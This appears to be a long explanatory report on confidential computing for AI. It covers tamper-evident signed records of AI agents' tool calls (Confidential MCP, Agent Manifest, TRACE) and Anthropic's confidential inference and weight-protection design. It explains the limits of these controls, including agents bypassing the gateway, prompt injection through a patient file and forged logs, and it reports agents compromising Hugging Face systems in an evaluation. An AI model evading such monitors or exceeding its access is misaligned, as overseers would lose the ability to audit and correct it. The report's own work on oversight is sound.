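On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published an internal Claude model's discovery of a faster quantum attack on certain lattice problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (November 2026), in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, concluded that the attack doesn't break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, though it expects the attack to improve. NIST (December 2026), in *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security*, said it remains confident in its standards. Opaque's choice of standards therefore still looks reasonable, but CKKS also depends on a lattice problem and would need its own assessment.

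### Customers and performance claims

ServiceNow's help desk is the best-documented deployment. *Confidential agentic AI on Azure helps ServiceNow respond to sales commission inquiries* (Hande, 2025), an article on Microsoft's website, reports that average response times fell from four days to eight seconds and that 74 percent of the agent's answers were accurate. Constellation Research's *Vinay Pillai*, an award entry about the ServiceNow executive behind the project, adds that the desk had 70 people serving more than 6,000 salespeople and that operating costs fell by 56 percent.

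These figures don't fit together well. The award entry gives the accuracy as 94 percent in one place and 74 percent in another. It also says that complex questions took up to four days, which would make four days the maximum, not the average. If 74 percent is right, about one answer in four was wrong or incomplete, which matters when the questions are about people's pay. The speed came from automating the work, so the same agent would have been at least as fast on ordinary servers, although ServiceNow might not have let it use the data there.

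AMD's *From Risk to Resilience* (2026) describes the second detailed case, which involves no agent. A large American debt buyer, probably Encore Capital, received files containing Social Security numbers from hundreds of debt settlement companies. Its staff used to process the files unencrypted. With Opaque, the settlement companies connected encrypted files to a platform in the buyer's Azure account. The platform checked its own attestation, ran approved analyses in TEEs and passed the results to the buyer's staff. The buyer also wanted proof that it had deleted the data afterwards. AMD lists faster work and lower risk as benefits but gives no measurements.

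Less is public about the others. Bloomfilter, which makes software for tracking the progress of programming projects, installed Opaque from Microsoft's online marketplace and had pilots running within days, according to Opaque's *Unlocking AI-Powered Software Development with Confidential Data*. Accenture used Opaque's gateway on a client project, and RiskStream, an insurance industry group, used the platform to share data for detecting fraud. Opaque's home page also showed the logos of Wells Fargo, Ant Group and Microsoft.

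Anthropic's logo was there too, but Opaque's announcements don't explain what Anthropic used the platform for. The June slides also list Anthropic among the outside model services that an agent could call. They name Anthropic, ServiceNow and Accenture as design partners for Opaque's report on how company AI systems leak data.

Opaque advertised that customers got AI into production four to five times faster and cut deployment costs by up to 67 percent. It did not explain in the Studio launch release or on its home page what it compared, how many customers it measured or how it measured them, and no published method seems to exist. Its claims also varied. In the release, Opaque gave the 67 percent figure without "up to" and promised accuracy of up to 99 percent, while on the home page it promised up to three times better "inference quality". AMD was more careful in its white paper, saying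 only that customers "may see faster time-to-production for selected workloads".

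## Signed records of what an AI agent did

Suppose a hospital hires a billing company, and the company's AI agent reads patient records and files insurance claims. The hospital forbids the agent to email records to outsiders and requires it to remove therapists' notes from a record before sending it to an insurer. Then a patient complains that an insurer has seen notes from her therapy. The hospital asks the billing company what the agent did, and the company sends its logs.

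The logs may be accurate, but the company's administrators could have edited them, and neither the hospital nor a regulator can tell whether they did. Opaque worked on this problem in three open-source projects. Confidential MCP checks an agent's tool calls inside a TEE and signs a record of them. Agent Manifest describes the agent that the company was supposed to be running. TRACE, short for Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence, is a common format for the signed records.

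Siddique compares such records with two tools companies already have. Authorization determines whether an agent may make a call. Tracing follows a request from one system to the next, but an outsider has to trust whoever kept the trace. The problem grew on July 28, 2026, when a new version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) dropped sessions. Until then, at least one machine had access to a whole exchange between an agent and a tool. Now any request can go to any copy of the tool's server, so Siddique argues that the evidence should accompany each call.

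### Checking calls inside a TEE

The Agent Governance Toolkit, which Siddique created at Microsoft, checks an agent's actions against written rules before allowing them. According to Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, evaluating the rules takes less than a tenth of a millisecond. But the toolkit is ordinary software, so whoever administers the machine can interfere with it.

AgenTrust's *cMCP* (2026), the documentation for Confidential MCP, lists what could go wrong with a check of this kind. (AgenTrust is the name under which Opaque's team published these projects.) An administrator could replace the approved rules. An attacker could exploit a flaw in the program to turn a refusal into a permission. Anyone who has the program's signing key could sign a false log.

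Confidential MCP therefore moves the check into a gateway, a program between the agent and its tools, and runs the gateway in a TEE. Before the gateway accepts any calls, it hashes its own code, its settings and the written policy. On AMD and Intel machines, it puts the hash in the part of the attestation report that software can fill with its own data. If the billing company later loads a different policy, the gateway produces a new attestation with a different hash.

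The agent sends each call to the gateway instead of the tool. The gateway applies the policy and allows the call, blocks it, or redacts it by removing the forbidden parts and sending on the rest. When the billing agent asks the hospital's database for a patient's record, the gateway lets the request through. If the agent tries to email the record to an outside address, the gateway returns an error and the email service never receives the request. When the agent files the claim, the gateway removes the therapist's notes, provided the policy describes them well enough for software to find them.

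At the end of the session, the gateway signs a record with a key that never leaves the TEE. The attestation covers the matching public key, so the hospital can confirm that the signature came from the attested gateway. It can also compare the policy hash with the hash of the rules it approved. The hospital can do both checks without the billing company's help.

The hospital has to know which of three modes the gateway was in, because in two of them the agent could email records freely even with the approved policy in place and the right hash. By default the gateway enforces the policy. In advisory mode it logs forbidden calls but lets them through, which is useful while a company is still adjusting its rules. In silent mode it evaluates the policy without blocking or logging anything.

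### Three calls in a hash chain

The gateway adds each call to a hash chain, which works like the registers that record how a TDX virtual machine started up. Each value in the chain is

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ entryᵢ)

where H is a hash function and ‖ means that the previous value and the new entry are joined end to end.

In a toy version of the chain, each entry has a three-digit code. The chain starts at 0, and each new value is the previous value multiplied by 37, plus the entry's code, with only the last three digits kept. Suppose the billing company tries to hide the attempt to email a record by replacing the second entry with a harmless calendar lookup whose code is 219.

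| Call | What the gateway logged | Code | Chain value | Chain value after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Patient database, allowed | 112 | 112 | 112 |
| 2 | Email, blocked | 540 | 684 | 363 |
| 3 | Insurer's claims service, redacted | 305 | 613 | 736 |

The third entry is unchanged, but its chain value is different because it depends on the second entry's. The signed record contains the original final value, 613. When the hospital recalculates the chain from the altered log, it gets 736, so it knows someone has tampered with the log.

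With the toy rule, the company could cheat by also changing the third code to 182, which brings the final value back to 613. With a cryptographic hash, the company would have no practical way to do this. It can't sign a new record with 736 in it either, because the key is inside the TEE. Since the signed record includes the chain's length, the company also can't drop the last call without detection.

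A chain can be useful without special hardware. Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification* describes chained records of the changes made during a session, with a summary that outsiders can use to check them. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the company that operates the agent signs each record, and an independent service keeps the chain. Once the billing company has deposited its records with such a service, it can't rewrite them, but it can still deposit a false one. The TEE is meant to stop it from, for example, logging an email to an outsider as a calendar lookup.

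### What the agent was supposed to be

The policy is only one of the things that determine how an agent behaves. A billing company could leave the policy alone and rewrite the agent's instructions, or give it a different set of documents to consult. An Agent Manifest is a signed document that fixes these things when the company deploys the agent. The documentation for *Agent Manifest SDK*, the programming library for the format, lists ten items:

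- the system prompt, which contains the agent's standing instructions
- the policy
- the descriptions of the tools it may call
- the model
- the collection of documents it can search
- its approved starting memory
- the log of its decisions
- the chain of people and agents that delegated the task to it
- the origin of its software
- any human approvals

The manifest contains a hash for most of these. If someone at the billing company changes one word of the system prompt, its hash changes, and a verifier that has the new hash reports that it doesn't match the one in the manifest. A manifest has an expiry date (90 days after signing, in the documentation's example), and its issuer can revoke it earlier.

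The same example fills in only three of the ten items: the system prompt, the policy and the model. The company could therefore swap the agent's whole document collection and the manifest would stay valid, so a hospital that receives a valid manifest should check which items it covers.

### Inside a TRACE record

A manifest describes an agent before it starts work, while a TRACE record covers a particular run. AgenTrust's *TRACE* (2026), which introduced version 0.1 of the format, includes a sample record for an agent that processes payments. The record is a single signed package in the Entity Attestation Token format, which the IETF had already standardized. Most of the record's fields also reuse existing standards.

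| Field | Contents in the sample | What it helps an outsider establish | Standard it reuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | A payments agent in live use | Which agent the record is about | SPIFFE, a naming system for running software |
| Model | Claude Sonnet 4.6, a version and a hash of the weights | Which model the agent used | SPDX and CycloneDX, formats for listing software components |
| Runtime | AMD SEV-SNP and a measurement | What code the TEE loaded | The IETF's attestation architecture |
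| Policy | A hash, version 1.2.0, "enforce" | Which rules applied, and whether they could block a call | None listed |
| Data class | "Confidential" | How sensitive the data was, according to its label | None listed |
| Tool transcript | A hash and a count of three calls | Whether a list of tool calls is complete and unaltered | MCP and A2A, a protocol for messages between agents |
| Build provenance | A build service and a hash | Where the software came from | SLSA, a framework for documenting how software was built |
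| Appraisal | "Affirming", with a verifier's address | What a verifier concluded | EAR, a draft format for verifiers' results |
| Transparency | An entry in a public registry | Whether someone logged the record publicly | SCITT, a draft design for append-only logs |

The hospital needs both the runtime and build fields. A measurement is only a long number, so the hospital also needs to know which program produces it. Build provenance connects the program's files to a build service and, through it, to source code that an expert can read. Without that connection, the hospital could confirm that the same program ran every day but wouldn't know what the program does.

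The policy hash works similarly. If the hospital has a copy of the approved rules, it can hash them and compare the result with the record. An insurer or regulator without a copy learns only that some set of rules was in place.

The transcript in the first version contained only a hash and the number of calls, so an auditor also needed the underlying log. Version 0.2 adds an entry for each call, listing the tool's name, the class of data and the gateway's decision. The auditor in the billing case could see that the agent tried to send confidential data by email and that the gateway stopped it. The entry wouldn't name the patient, which would protect her privacy, but the hospital would need another source to connect the call with her complaint.

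Data class is one of the weaker fields because the gateway records whatever label the data has been given. If someone has marked therapy notes as ordinary business data, the gateway will record that wrong label.

The appraisal contains the verifier's conclusion, which is useful only if the hospital trusts the verifier, according to an IETF draft on credentials. If the billing company chose the verifier, a result of "affirming" gives the hospital little extra assurance. The hospital could ask for the original evidence and check it independently.

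The transparency field addresses the risk that a company generates a record for every run but hands over only the flattering ones. A public registry whose entries can't be changed or deleted makes this harder if the company has to register every record. In July, Siddique described this part of Confidential MCP as still in progress.

### A model that runs somewhere else

The sample record includes a hash of Claude's weights, which most companies that use Claude couldn't supply because Anthropic doesn't publish the weights. A billing company that uses Claude through Anthropic's API only sends and receives text, so it has no weights to hash.

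Agent Manifest handles this case more realistically. The manifest contains a hash of the model's files if the model runs on the company's own machines, but only the provider's name, the model's name and a version label if the model is behind a remote interface. The example in the documentation is a Claude model with no hash.

A version label records which model the company asked for, or thinks it asked for. The provider could answer with a smaller model at busy times, or update the model without changing the label, and the record would look the same. Confidential MCP's gateway can't detect this because it sits between the agent and its tools, while the model is on the other side of the agent. The gateway's attestation covers its own code, so a record with a false model name would still have a valid signature.

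Reliable evidence about a remote model has to come from the provider. The provider could run the model in a TEE, have the software there hash the weights as it loads them, and return an attestation of the hash with each answer. Customers could compare that hash with a published one without seeing the weights. This would let the hospital confirm that the model it tested in March was the one that handled claims in June, but not that the model handles claims well.

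Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are easier to verify because the customer can calculate the hash of the weights. They still need the TEE. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026) quotes Opaque as saying that having the weights doesn't prove that an approved model "ran unmodified".

### What a valid record leaves open

According to Infosecurity Magazine, Opaque's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, said that wide adoption of TRACE would make it possible to limit what agents do and to prove afterwards what they did. The projects' own developers make more modest claims in their documentation.

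A policy hash identifies the rules but doesn't show that they are good. In an example from Microsoft's documentation, an agent reads a customer list and posts it to a public channel, and the policy allows both actions. The Agent Governance Toolkit evaluates each action separately, so it misses harm caused by the combination. Every field in a Confidential MCP record of such a leak would be valid, but the record would show the two calls in order, so an investigator could find the leak afterwards.

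The record also leaves out the model's reasoning. A patient's file might contain a hidden instruction for the agent to send data somewhere, an attack known as prompt injection. The transcript would list the resulting call but not its cause. Microsoft says the toolkit doesn't detect this kind of attack or check whether the content passed to an allowed tool is true.

Microsoft's logs record what the agent attempted and whether the toolkit allowed it, but not the result of the call. Confidential MCP has a similar limit, because the tool's server runs outside the gateway's TEE. The gateway can record that it passed a redacted claim to the insurer's system, but it can't attest to what that system did with the claim or whether its answer was correct. Siddique leaves attestation of the tool server to a second phase of the project.

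In the billing case, a record would only partly help the hospital. If it lists the claim as redacted, the therapist's notes may have reached the insurer by another route, or the redaction rule may have missed some of them. If it lists the claim as allowed without redaction, the hospital has good evidence that either the billing company or its own policy was at fault.

An agent could also bypass the gateway. The record covers only the calls that the gateway handled, and an agent with its own network connection and a password for the email service could make others. The company has to block those routes separately. AgenTrust offers a sandbox for confining agents on Linux but describes it as experimental. To promote TRACE, Opaque cited a security evaluation in which OpenAI agents compromised systems at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Opaque argued correctly that written policies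 and sandbox settings don't prove which controls stayed in force, but a gateway can't record what an agent does after bypassing it.

Confidential MCP has a software mode for trying it out on any computer. The records have the same signatures and hash chains, but without a TEE the billing company's administrators can reach the signing key. They could invent three calls, build a valid chain from them and sign it. A record from this mode can protect against changes by someone who doesn't have the key, but it doesn't protect the hospital against the company that produced it.

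A record made on real hardware depends on that hardware being secure. Siddique's design assumes that attackers have no physical access to the hardware, so it doesn't protect against physical attacks like TEE.fail.

### Tests on real hardware

By late July 2026, the project had tested its verifiers on a real AMD SEV-SNP report from Microsoft's Azure cloud and a real Intel TDX report from Google's. Siddique describes both tests as complete from end to end. They show that the verifier can read and check real reports, but not how the gateway holds up against an attacker.

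The project hadn't yet done the same for the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that records and signs what a computer loads as it starts. Cloud companies often provide a virtual version. A TPM can be used to verify the gateway's code, but it doesn't encrypt the gateway's memory, so AgenTrust rates its assurance as medium and that of the AMD and Intel TEEs as high.

The distinction matters because the gateway chooses the hardware automatically by default. In the June release of *cMCP*, it looked first for an AMD or Intel TEE and used a TPM only if it found neither. In the later documentation, it checks first for an Azure confidential virtual machine, then for a TPM, and only then for the AMD and Intel features. On a Google machine with both TDX and a virtual TPM, the automatic setting may therefore pick the TPM, which is the weaker option. A company can avoid this by naming the hardware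 in its settings, and a hospital can check which hardware was used by looking at the platform field in the record.

The June release could also fall back to software mode automatically if it found no suitable hardware. In that case, the later version will not start unless someone has deliberately switched on the development mode.

Support for GPUs is less clear. AgenTrust lists Nvidia's H100 among the hardware the gateway runs on, but elsewhere describes GPU support as planned. Siddique also called it future work. The June release included an option for Opaque's own commercial platform, but the code for that option was a placeholder.

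### From the launch to the Linux Foundation

Opaque (2026) launched Confidential MCP and Agent Manifest on June 23 at the Confidential Computing Summit. Opaque had created the summit and by then hosted it jointly with the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that manages many open-source projects. AgenTrust published TRACE 0.1 for the same event and described both TRACE and Confidential MCP as developer previews that could still change in ways that break existing software.

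AgenTrust first planned to submit TRACE to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation. On August 25, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that Opaque had contributed the format, which the Linux Foundation promised to govern without favoring any vendor. In the release, Siddique said the move meant that "no single company gets to define what counts as proof." The Linux Foundation also credited AMD, Intel, Microsoft and TII as co-developers.

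The release also named the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, as host of the technical work. That arrangement fell through or had never been settled. The Linux Foundation reissued the release as a correction, and Infosecurity Magazine reported that both the foundation and Opaque had removed every mention of the coalition. Neither seems to have explained why.

The foundation reported nearly 135,000 downloads of TRACE in its first ten weeks. Downloads are a poor measure of adoption because automated systems download the same package each time they build or test a program. A list of companies that accept TRACE records as evidence would be more informative, but none seems to be public.

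TRACE's charter, which sets out who makes decisions in the project and how, was still unfinished when Anthropic bought Opaque. Its rules were supposed to keep any one company from controlling the format. TRACE's developers were aiming for version 1.0 in 2027.

### Who maintains TRACE after the sale

Opaque's team joined Anthropic, which probably now employs most of the people who wrote the first version of TRACE. Whether Siddique is one of them isn't public, nor is a list of the format's current maintainers. 三村 reported that the open-source work would continue, but not who would be paid to do it.

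Anthropic sells a model that many agents use, and TRACE records are supposed to let outsiders check those agents. Several open questions in the format therefore affect Anthropic directly. For example, version 1.0 could require an attested hash for a remote model or accept a version label. A label would suit any provider that doesn't run its models in TEEs, while a strict requirement would favor Anthropic if it offered attested inference before its competitors did. Either way, rivals and customers would have reason to ask whose interests had shaped the decision.

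Siddique described the general problem in July, before the sale, when he wrote that a format "governed in practice by its largest implementer" tends to drift toward that company's needs. At the time the largest implementer was Opaque, a company of modest size that didn't make models.

Nobody can stop others from using the format, because AgenTrust published TRACE under a license that lets anyone copy and change it, including for commercial use, as long as they give credit. The licenses for Confidential MCP and Agent Manifest are similarly permissive. The Linux Foundation hosts the TRACE specification, and two chipmakers, Microsoft, and TII helped develop it. If Anthropic's employees pushed through a version that suited only Anthropic, the others could continue from an earlier one.

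This is a good answer to the fear that Anthropic might close the format or charge for it, but a weaker one to the risk of neglect and slow drift. A foundation that holds the specification still needs engineers to write the next version, and many of those who know the code best now work for Anthropic, which has its own priorities. The other companies could assign their own engineers. AMD and Intel have a commercial reason to do so, since every hardware-backed record requires a processor with a TEE.

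Anthropic has been in a similar position with MCP, which it created and then gave to the Agentic AI Foundation. OpenAI and the payments company Block also contributed founding projects, so at least some competitors were willing to work with Anthropic on those terms. According to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing of the Agentic AI Foundation*, the protocol's governance model stayed the same and its maintainers kept making the decisions, so transferring ownership of a project to a foundation may not change who runs it.

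Siddique proposed that anyone should be able to produce TRACE records for free, while companies could charge for vouching for them, much as certificate authorities vouch for websites. He acknowledged that such a business would bring back some of the concentration that an open format is meant to avoid. Opaque was an obvious candidate for the role, but it is closing. If Anthropic took on that role, a hospital that wanted to check a Claude agent would be relying on Claude's developer to approve the evidence. There is no public sign that Anthropic plans this. The hospital could avoid relying on Anthropic by running the open-source verifier itself or by hiring an auditor with no stake in the model.

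## Anthropic's design for running Claude on encrypted data

In June 2025, sixteen months before the Opaque sale, Anthropic published a design for running Claude on prompts that stay encrypted until the model needs them. Its partner was Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular. Anthropic's short post *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes the system it was building. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) covers the general principles and risks in 32 pages. Anthropic called its post a sketch of early research and said it was too soon to predict what features would come of it.

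The design aims to protect Claude's weights from theft and to keep users' data private. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat these aims as independent, so a system can achieve either one alone. For example, it could protect the weights while letting Anthropic's staff read every prompt. To protect the weights, Anthropic only has to satisfy itself that the right software is running, but to protect a hospital's records from everyone, including Anthropic, it has to satisfy the hospital of this.

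### From the hospital's prompt to Claude's answer

Suppose the hospital sends Claude a patient's record and asks for a summary. The request is encrypted when it reaches Anthropic. An API server decrypts it, turns the text into tokens, does most of the other work of handling the request, and encrypts the result.

The encrypted tokens then go to the inference server, which runs the model. Most of this server's software can't decrypt them. It passes them to the loader, a small program in a separate virtual machine. The loader decrypts the tokens and sends them to the accelerator, a GPU or similar chip that does the model's arithmetic. The loader then encrypts Claude's answer and sends it back through the API server, which presumably decrypts it to turn the tokens into text.

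The weights take a simpler route. Anthropic can store them encrypted, and only the loader decrypts them.

Anthropic designed the loader because not all accelerators fully supported confidential computing. An accelerator with full support can hold the decryption key, so the computer around it only forwards encrypted data. Without that support, a program outside the accelerator must decrypt the data and send it to the accelerator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is "not airtight", because the data is unencrypted as it travels from the processor to the accelerator.

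Keeping the loader small lets engineers change the rest of the inference server as often as they like without exposing the records, and it lets reviewers concentrate on the loader, which rarely changes.

### Why the loader runs only signed programs

The rest of the inference server interacts with the loader as if it were an accelerator. The server sends it programs, such as the calculations for a new version of Claude, and the loader runs them without needing information about how the model is built.

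Those programs work on decrypted records, so the loader accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's continuous integration server, which builds and tests the engineers' code. Otherwise, an intruder on the inference server could send a program that copies the hospital's records into the answer to the intruder's own request. The signature is meant to ensure that several engineers have reviewed the program.

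An attacker could still try to take over the machine that signs the programs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the build environment "an extremely fruitful target" for this reason.

### How the keyserver decides

The loader can't decrypt anything until a keyserver gives it the keys. A TPM reports a hash of what the loader's virtual machine loaded at startup. The keyserver releases the keys only if the hash shows that the machine is isolated as expected, runs the reviewed code, and has its debugging features turned off. If an administrator restarts the loader with debugging on to watch it work, the hash changes and the keyserver doesn't release the keys.

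The keyserver also has to stop accepting the hashes of old loader versions. If engineers replace a flawed loader but its hash is still approved, an attacker could start the old version and use the flaw to steal what it decrypts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this attack "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave".

The paper lists three places to put a keyserver that protects the weights. The cloud company's own key service is the most convenient, but anyone who takes over Anthropic's administrator account there could edit the access policy and decrypt the weights. A keyserver on a machine that Anthropic owns avoids that risk, but Anthropic has to build it securely and check attestations correctly. If the keyserver runs inside the TEE, the key never leaves the protected hardware, but this option is harder to build. Anthropic's post doesn't say which option it chose.

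### Who the hospital still has to trust

The API server reads the patient's record in full. Anthropic's post calls its security "equally important" but leaves it out of the discussion.

The hospital also has to trust the cloud company. In 2025 there was no well-established way for a processor to share encrypted memory with an accelerator. Anthropic said it would rely on its cloud providers to secure the hypervisor and the buildings until there was one. The loader's virtual machine would therefore lack the main protection of a TEE, and a dishonest hypervisor could read the records in its memory. The TPM might not help much against the cloud company either, because if it is virtual, the company's own software reports on the machine.

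Finally, the hospital has to trust Anthropic, which runs the keyserver and signs the programs. If Anthropic approved a loader that kept a copy of every record, whether by choice or under a court order, the keyserver would release the keys as usual and the hospital would see no difference.

Anthropic's post opens with the goal of making users' trust "cryptographically guaranteed". In the published design, Anthropic's keyserver receives that guarantee, and the hospital has to trust Anthropic's report of the result. The design would still make it much harder for an intruder or a single rogue employee to read prompts, but it doesn't protect the hospital from Anthropic itself.

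### What would convince a customer

Anthropic said it was exploring ways for other parties to check the code and run their own keyservers. The hospital, or an auditor it chose, could then withhold the key to its records from any loader it hadn't approved.

To approve a loader, the hospital would need to be able to work out its measurement independently. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend letting data owners read the source code and making the build reproducible, so that anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file. If only Anthropic can build the loader, the hospital cannot easily tell whether the running program matches the published source.

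An outside keyserver would add little protection while the API server can read the prompt. Anthropic would have to move the API server into a TEE as well, or let the hospital's software encrypt the prompt directly for the loader.

The TPM's hash covers the loader and its rule about signatures, but apparently not the signed programs that arrive later, so a hospital that approves the loader would in effect be approving everything Anthropic signs afterwards. Anthropic could reduce this risk by publishing a hash of each signed program in a log that nobody can secretly change. The log wouldn't stop a bad program from running, but it would leave evidence that anyone could check.

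### Slowing down a thief

Anthropic's other aim is to protect Claude's weights. Because the weights are very large and Claude's answers are small, an egress bandwidth limit, which caps how fast data can leave a group of machines, can slow theft of the weights while still letting answers through. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reported that Anthropic had put preliminary limits in place by May 2025. In the confidential inference post, the company suggested a further limit on servers that hold decrypted weights.

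Anthropic hasn't published the limit or the size of Claude's weights, but an invented example shows the effect. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and data can leave at 10 megabytes per second, copying them out takes

2,000,000 megabytes ÷ 10 megabytes per second = 200,000 seconds, or about 56 hours.

At 1 gigabyte per second, the thief would need only 33 minutes. The lower limit of 10 megabytes per second would hardly affect paying customers. A token is roughly four bytes of text, so that limit allows about 2.5 million tokens per second, ignoring the extra data sent with each message.

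The limit has to apply to all the machines together. If a hundred servers could each send 10 megabytes per second, a thief who controlled them all could split the file among them and finish in 33 minutes. Even with a combined limit of 10 megabytes per second, a thief could cut the time to 14 hours by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, though this would reduce the model's quality somewhat.

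The 56 hours help only if someone notices the theft and stops it. Anthropic expects to lower the limits over time until stealing the weights undetected becomes very difficult. A thief might send data slowly enough to avoid an alarm, but at 0.1 megabytes per second the theft would take 231 days, and Anthropic might replace the model before then.

A bandwidth limit on the inference servers doesn't protect the encrypted copy of the weights in storage, which someone could steal and keep until they had a chance to get the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the keyserver offline for especially risky models, except when a loader needs the weights. Anthropic also requires any employee who wants access to the weights to use a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval.

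### RAND's security levels

RAND, an American research organization, defined five security levels for model weights in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Irregular says its chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the report. The top two levels, SL4 and SL5, are for models so dangerous that states might try to steal them. SL5 is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states.

According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing at both levels, where it is available, with three assurances. Anthropic's 2025 design appears to meet one of them fully or nearly so:

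| RAND's requirement | Anthropic's published design |
|---|---|
| The TEE resists physical attacks | No. Anthropic relies on the cloud company's physical security |
| The key to the weights originates in the TEE and stays there | Unclear. The post describes a keyserver that sends keys to the loader |
| Experts fix, audit and sign the TEE's code in advance | Largely. Several engineers review the code, and a server signs it |

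The physical requirement is hard for anyone to meet, since cheap interposers have defeated the memory encryption in current Intel and AMD server chips.

For the most dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that even the developer might be denied access to the model's weights. The developer could train the model inside a TEE, or destroy every unencrypted copy of it once training ends.

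Anthropic's official security target in May 2025 was lower than SL4. Its AI Safety Level 3 was meant to stop criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and employees without access to the systems that handle weights. It was not meant to stop state hackers who target Anthropic specifically or insiders with that access.

*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a forum post, argues that Anthropic promised more than it could deliver in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which ties its safeguards to how dangerous its models are. The post counts spies at Google, Microsoft and Amazon as corporate spies, and these companies run the machines that hold Claude's weights. Anthropic's design gives the argument some support, because it relies on cloud companies to secure the hypervisor. But the argument doesn't show that Anthropic broke its promise. Anthropic requires its cloud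 partners to protect against insiders, have several people review code and require approval for access, and outsiders can't tell how well these measures work.

A developer could also build a special data center for its most dangerous models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes sites with limited connections, fixed software and tightly restricted physical access, and says they can be built now with proven technology. RAND recommends them for uses such as national security and emergency response. Such a site would be hard to use for a hospital that wants the newest Claude model every few months and wants it connected to the hospital's own databases.

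### What outsiders can verify at Apple, Google and Meta

Apple, Google and Meta already run AI services designed to keep personal data hidden from the provider. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* (June 2026) describes how Apple extended its service from its own data centers to Google's. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) covers a service for Google's phone features, and Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025, last updated October 2026) covers AI features in WhatsApp.

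| Service | Who decides whether the server is genuine | What outsiders can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | The user's device, which trusts only software that Apple has approved | All the programs, with research tools and access to live machines in a research mode |
| Google's Private AI Compute | Google's internal systems | Hashes of the programs and a summary of an outside audit |
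| Meta's Private Processing | The user's phone, using a log kept by Cloudflare | The programs, for eligible researchers; only hashes of the models and standing instructions |
| Anthropic's 2025 design | Anthropic's keyserver | Nothing announced |

Google's service is the closest to Anthropic's design. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) describes a 100-person-day review of it by the security consultancy NCC Group. The phone encrypts its request with a public key built into its software. The matching private key stays in a Google key service, which uses it only for servers that Google's central scheduler has approved after checking their attestations.

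The reviewers concluded that this gives users strong protection against a rogue employee. Google "as a whole organization" could still expose users' data, for example by having the scheduler approve a server that copies requests. A hospital using Anthropic's design would be in the same position. Google said in November 2025 that it planned to let outside experts inspect the attestations.

Anderson and colleagues considered Google's power over the data unavoidable, since Google designs the chips that process it. Anthropic could divide that power more easily because it runs Claude on other companies' chips. One company could make the hardware, another could run the keyserver, and Anthropic could write the software. They would have to cooperate to read a hospital's records, unless one of them found a flaw to exploit.

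Apple has taken some steps in this direction. It requires attestation from at least two roots of trust, made by different companies, for any component that could leak user data if compromised, so one stolen Intel key should not be enough to fake such a component. Apple also keeps a permanent public record of the Google machines in its service, which would make a processor in someone's garage easier to reject. In *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026), Google says the two companies also developed an open-source version of the software that hosts the virtual machines, so that outsiders can examine that layer too. Apple said it would phase in the full protections over the summer of 2026.

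Meta's design gives the phone the most direct role. The phone checks AMD's signature and then confirms that Cloudflare has logged the measurement. To run a program that copied messages, Meta would first have to put that program's hash in a log it doesn't control. The log is a simple list, so users have to trust Cloudflare not to rewrite it.

Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2026), a security review, found that outsiders couldn't reproduce Meta's virtual machine images, which made independent review harder, and that Meta's attestations weren't tied to Meta's own machines. Meta now logs the identities of its authorized machines, which seems to fix the second problem. NCC Group (2025), which reviewed the WhatsApp service separately, said the service would be fully verifiable only if Meta made every file open source and covered it by attestation. None of the three companies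 has done this.

### What Claude runs on

Anthropic's main reason for building the loader has weakened since 2025, at least for Nvidia chips. In *Verifiable, private AI*, Lugani and Narjala (2026) announced that Google Cloud customers could use Nvidia's Hopper GPUs in Confidential Space, a service for combining data from several parties inside TEEs. Google also offered a preview of confidential machines with one type of Blackwell GPU. Apple's service already runs on Blackwell GPUs in Google's data centers. On such machines, the processor and GPU can exchange encrypted data, and Anthropic would no longer have to trust the hypervisor with the contents of the loader's memory.

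The same announcement included two other things that Anthropic's design lacked. Intel can now check the attestations of Confidential Space machines before a keyserver releases any keys, so the customer doesn't have to rely on Google to verify its own computers. Google also released open-source software that encrypts a prompt on the customer's computer and decrypts it only inside the TEE. Anthropic could use similar software to close the gap at the API server.

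Anthropic also uses Google's accelerators, called TPUs. Google says its hardened TPU platform, available from the sixth generation onward, offers privacy and security "comparable to a typical TEE". But it describes the platform as part of its own service, with Google's internal systems checking the attestations. This leaves unclear whether Anthropic could rent the same protection and let a hospital verify it.

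Vucense (2026) reported that Amazon would deploy up to 5 gigawatts of its Trainium chips for training and running Claude. Anthropic couldn't use that capacity for confidential processing if it offered the service only on Nvidia GPUs. On chips that lack the necessary features, Anthropic could fall back on the loader and trust the cloud company for the rest.

The list of cloud companies is also growing. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.1 after inking $35B cloud deal with Lambda*, reported another large supplier. If the protection depends partly on the cloud company's staff and buildings, the hospital needs to know which company will process its records, because it might decide differently for each one.

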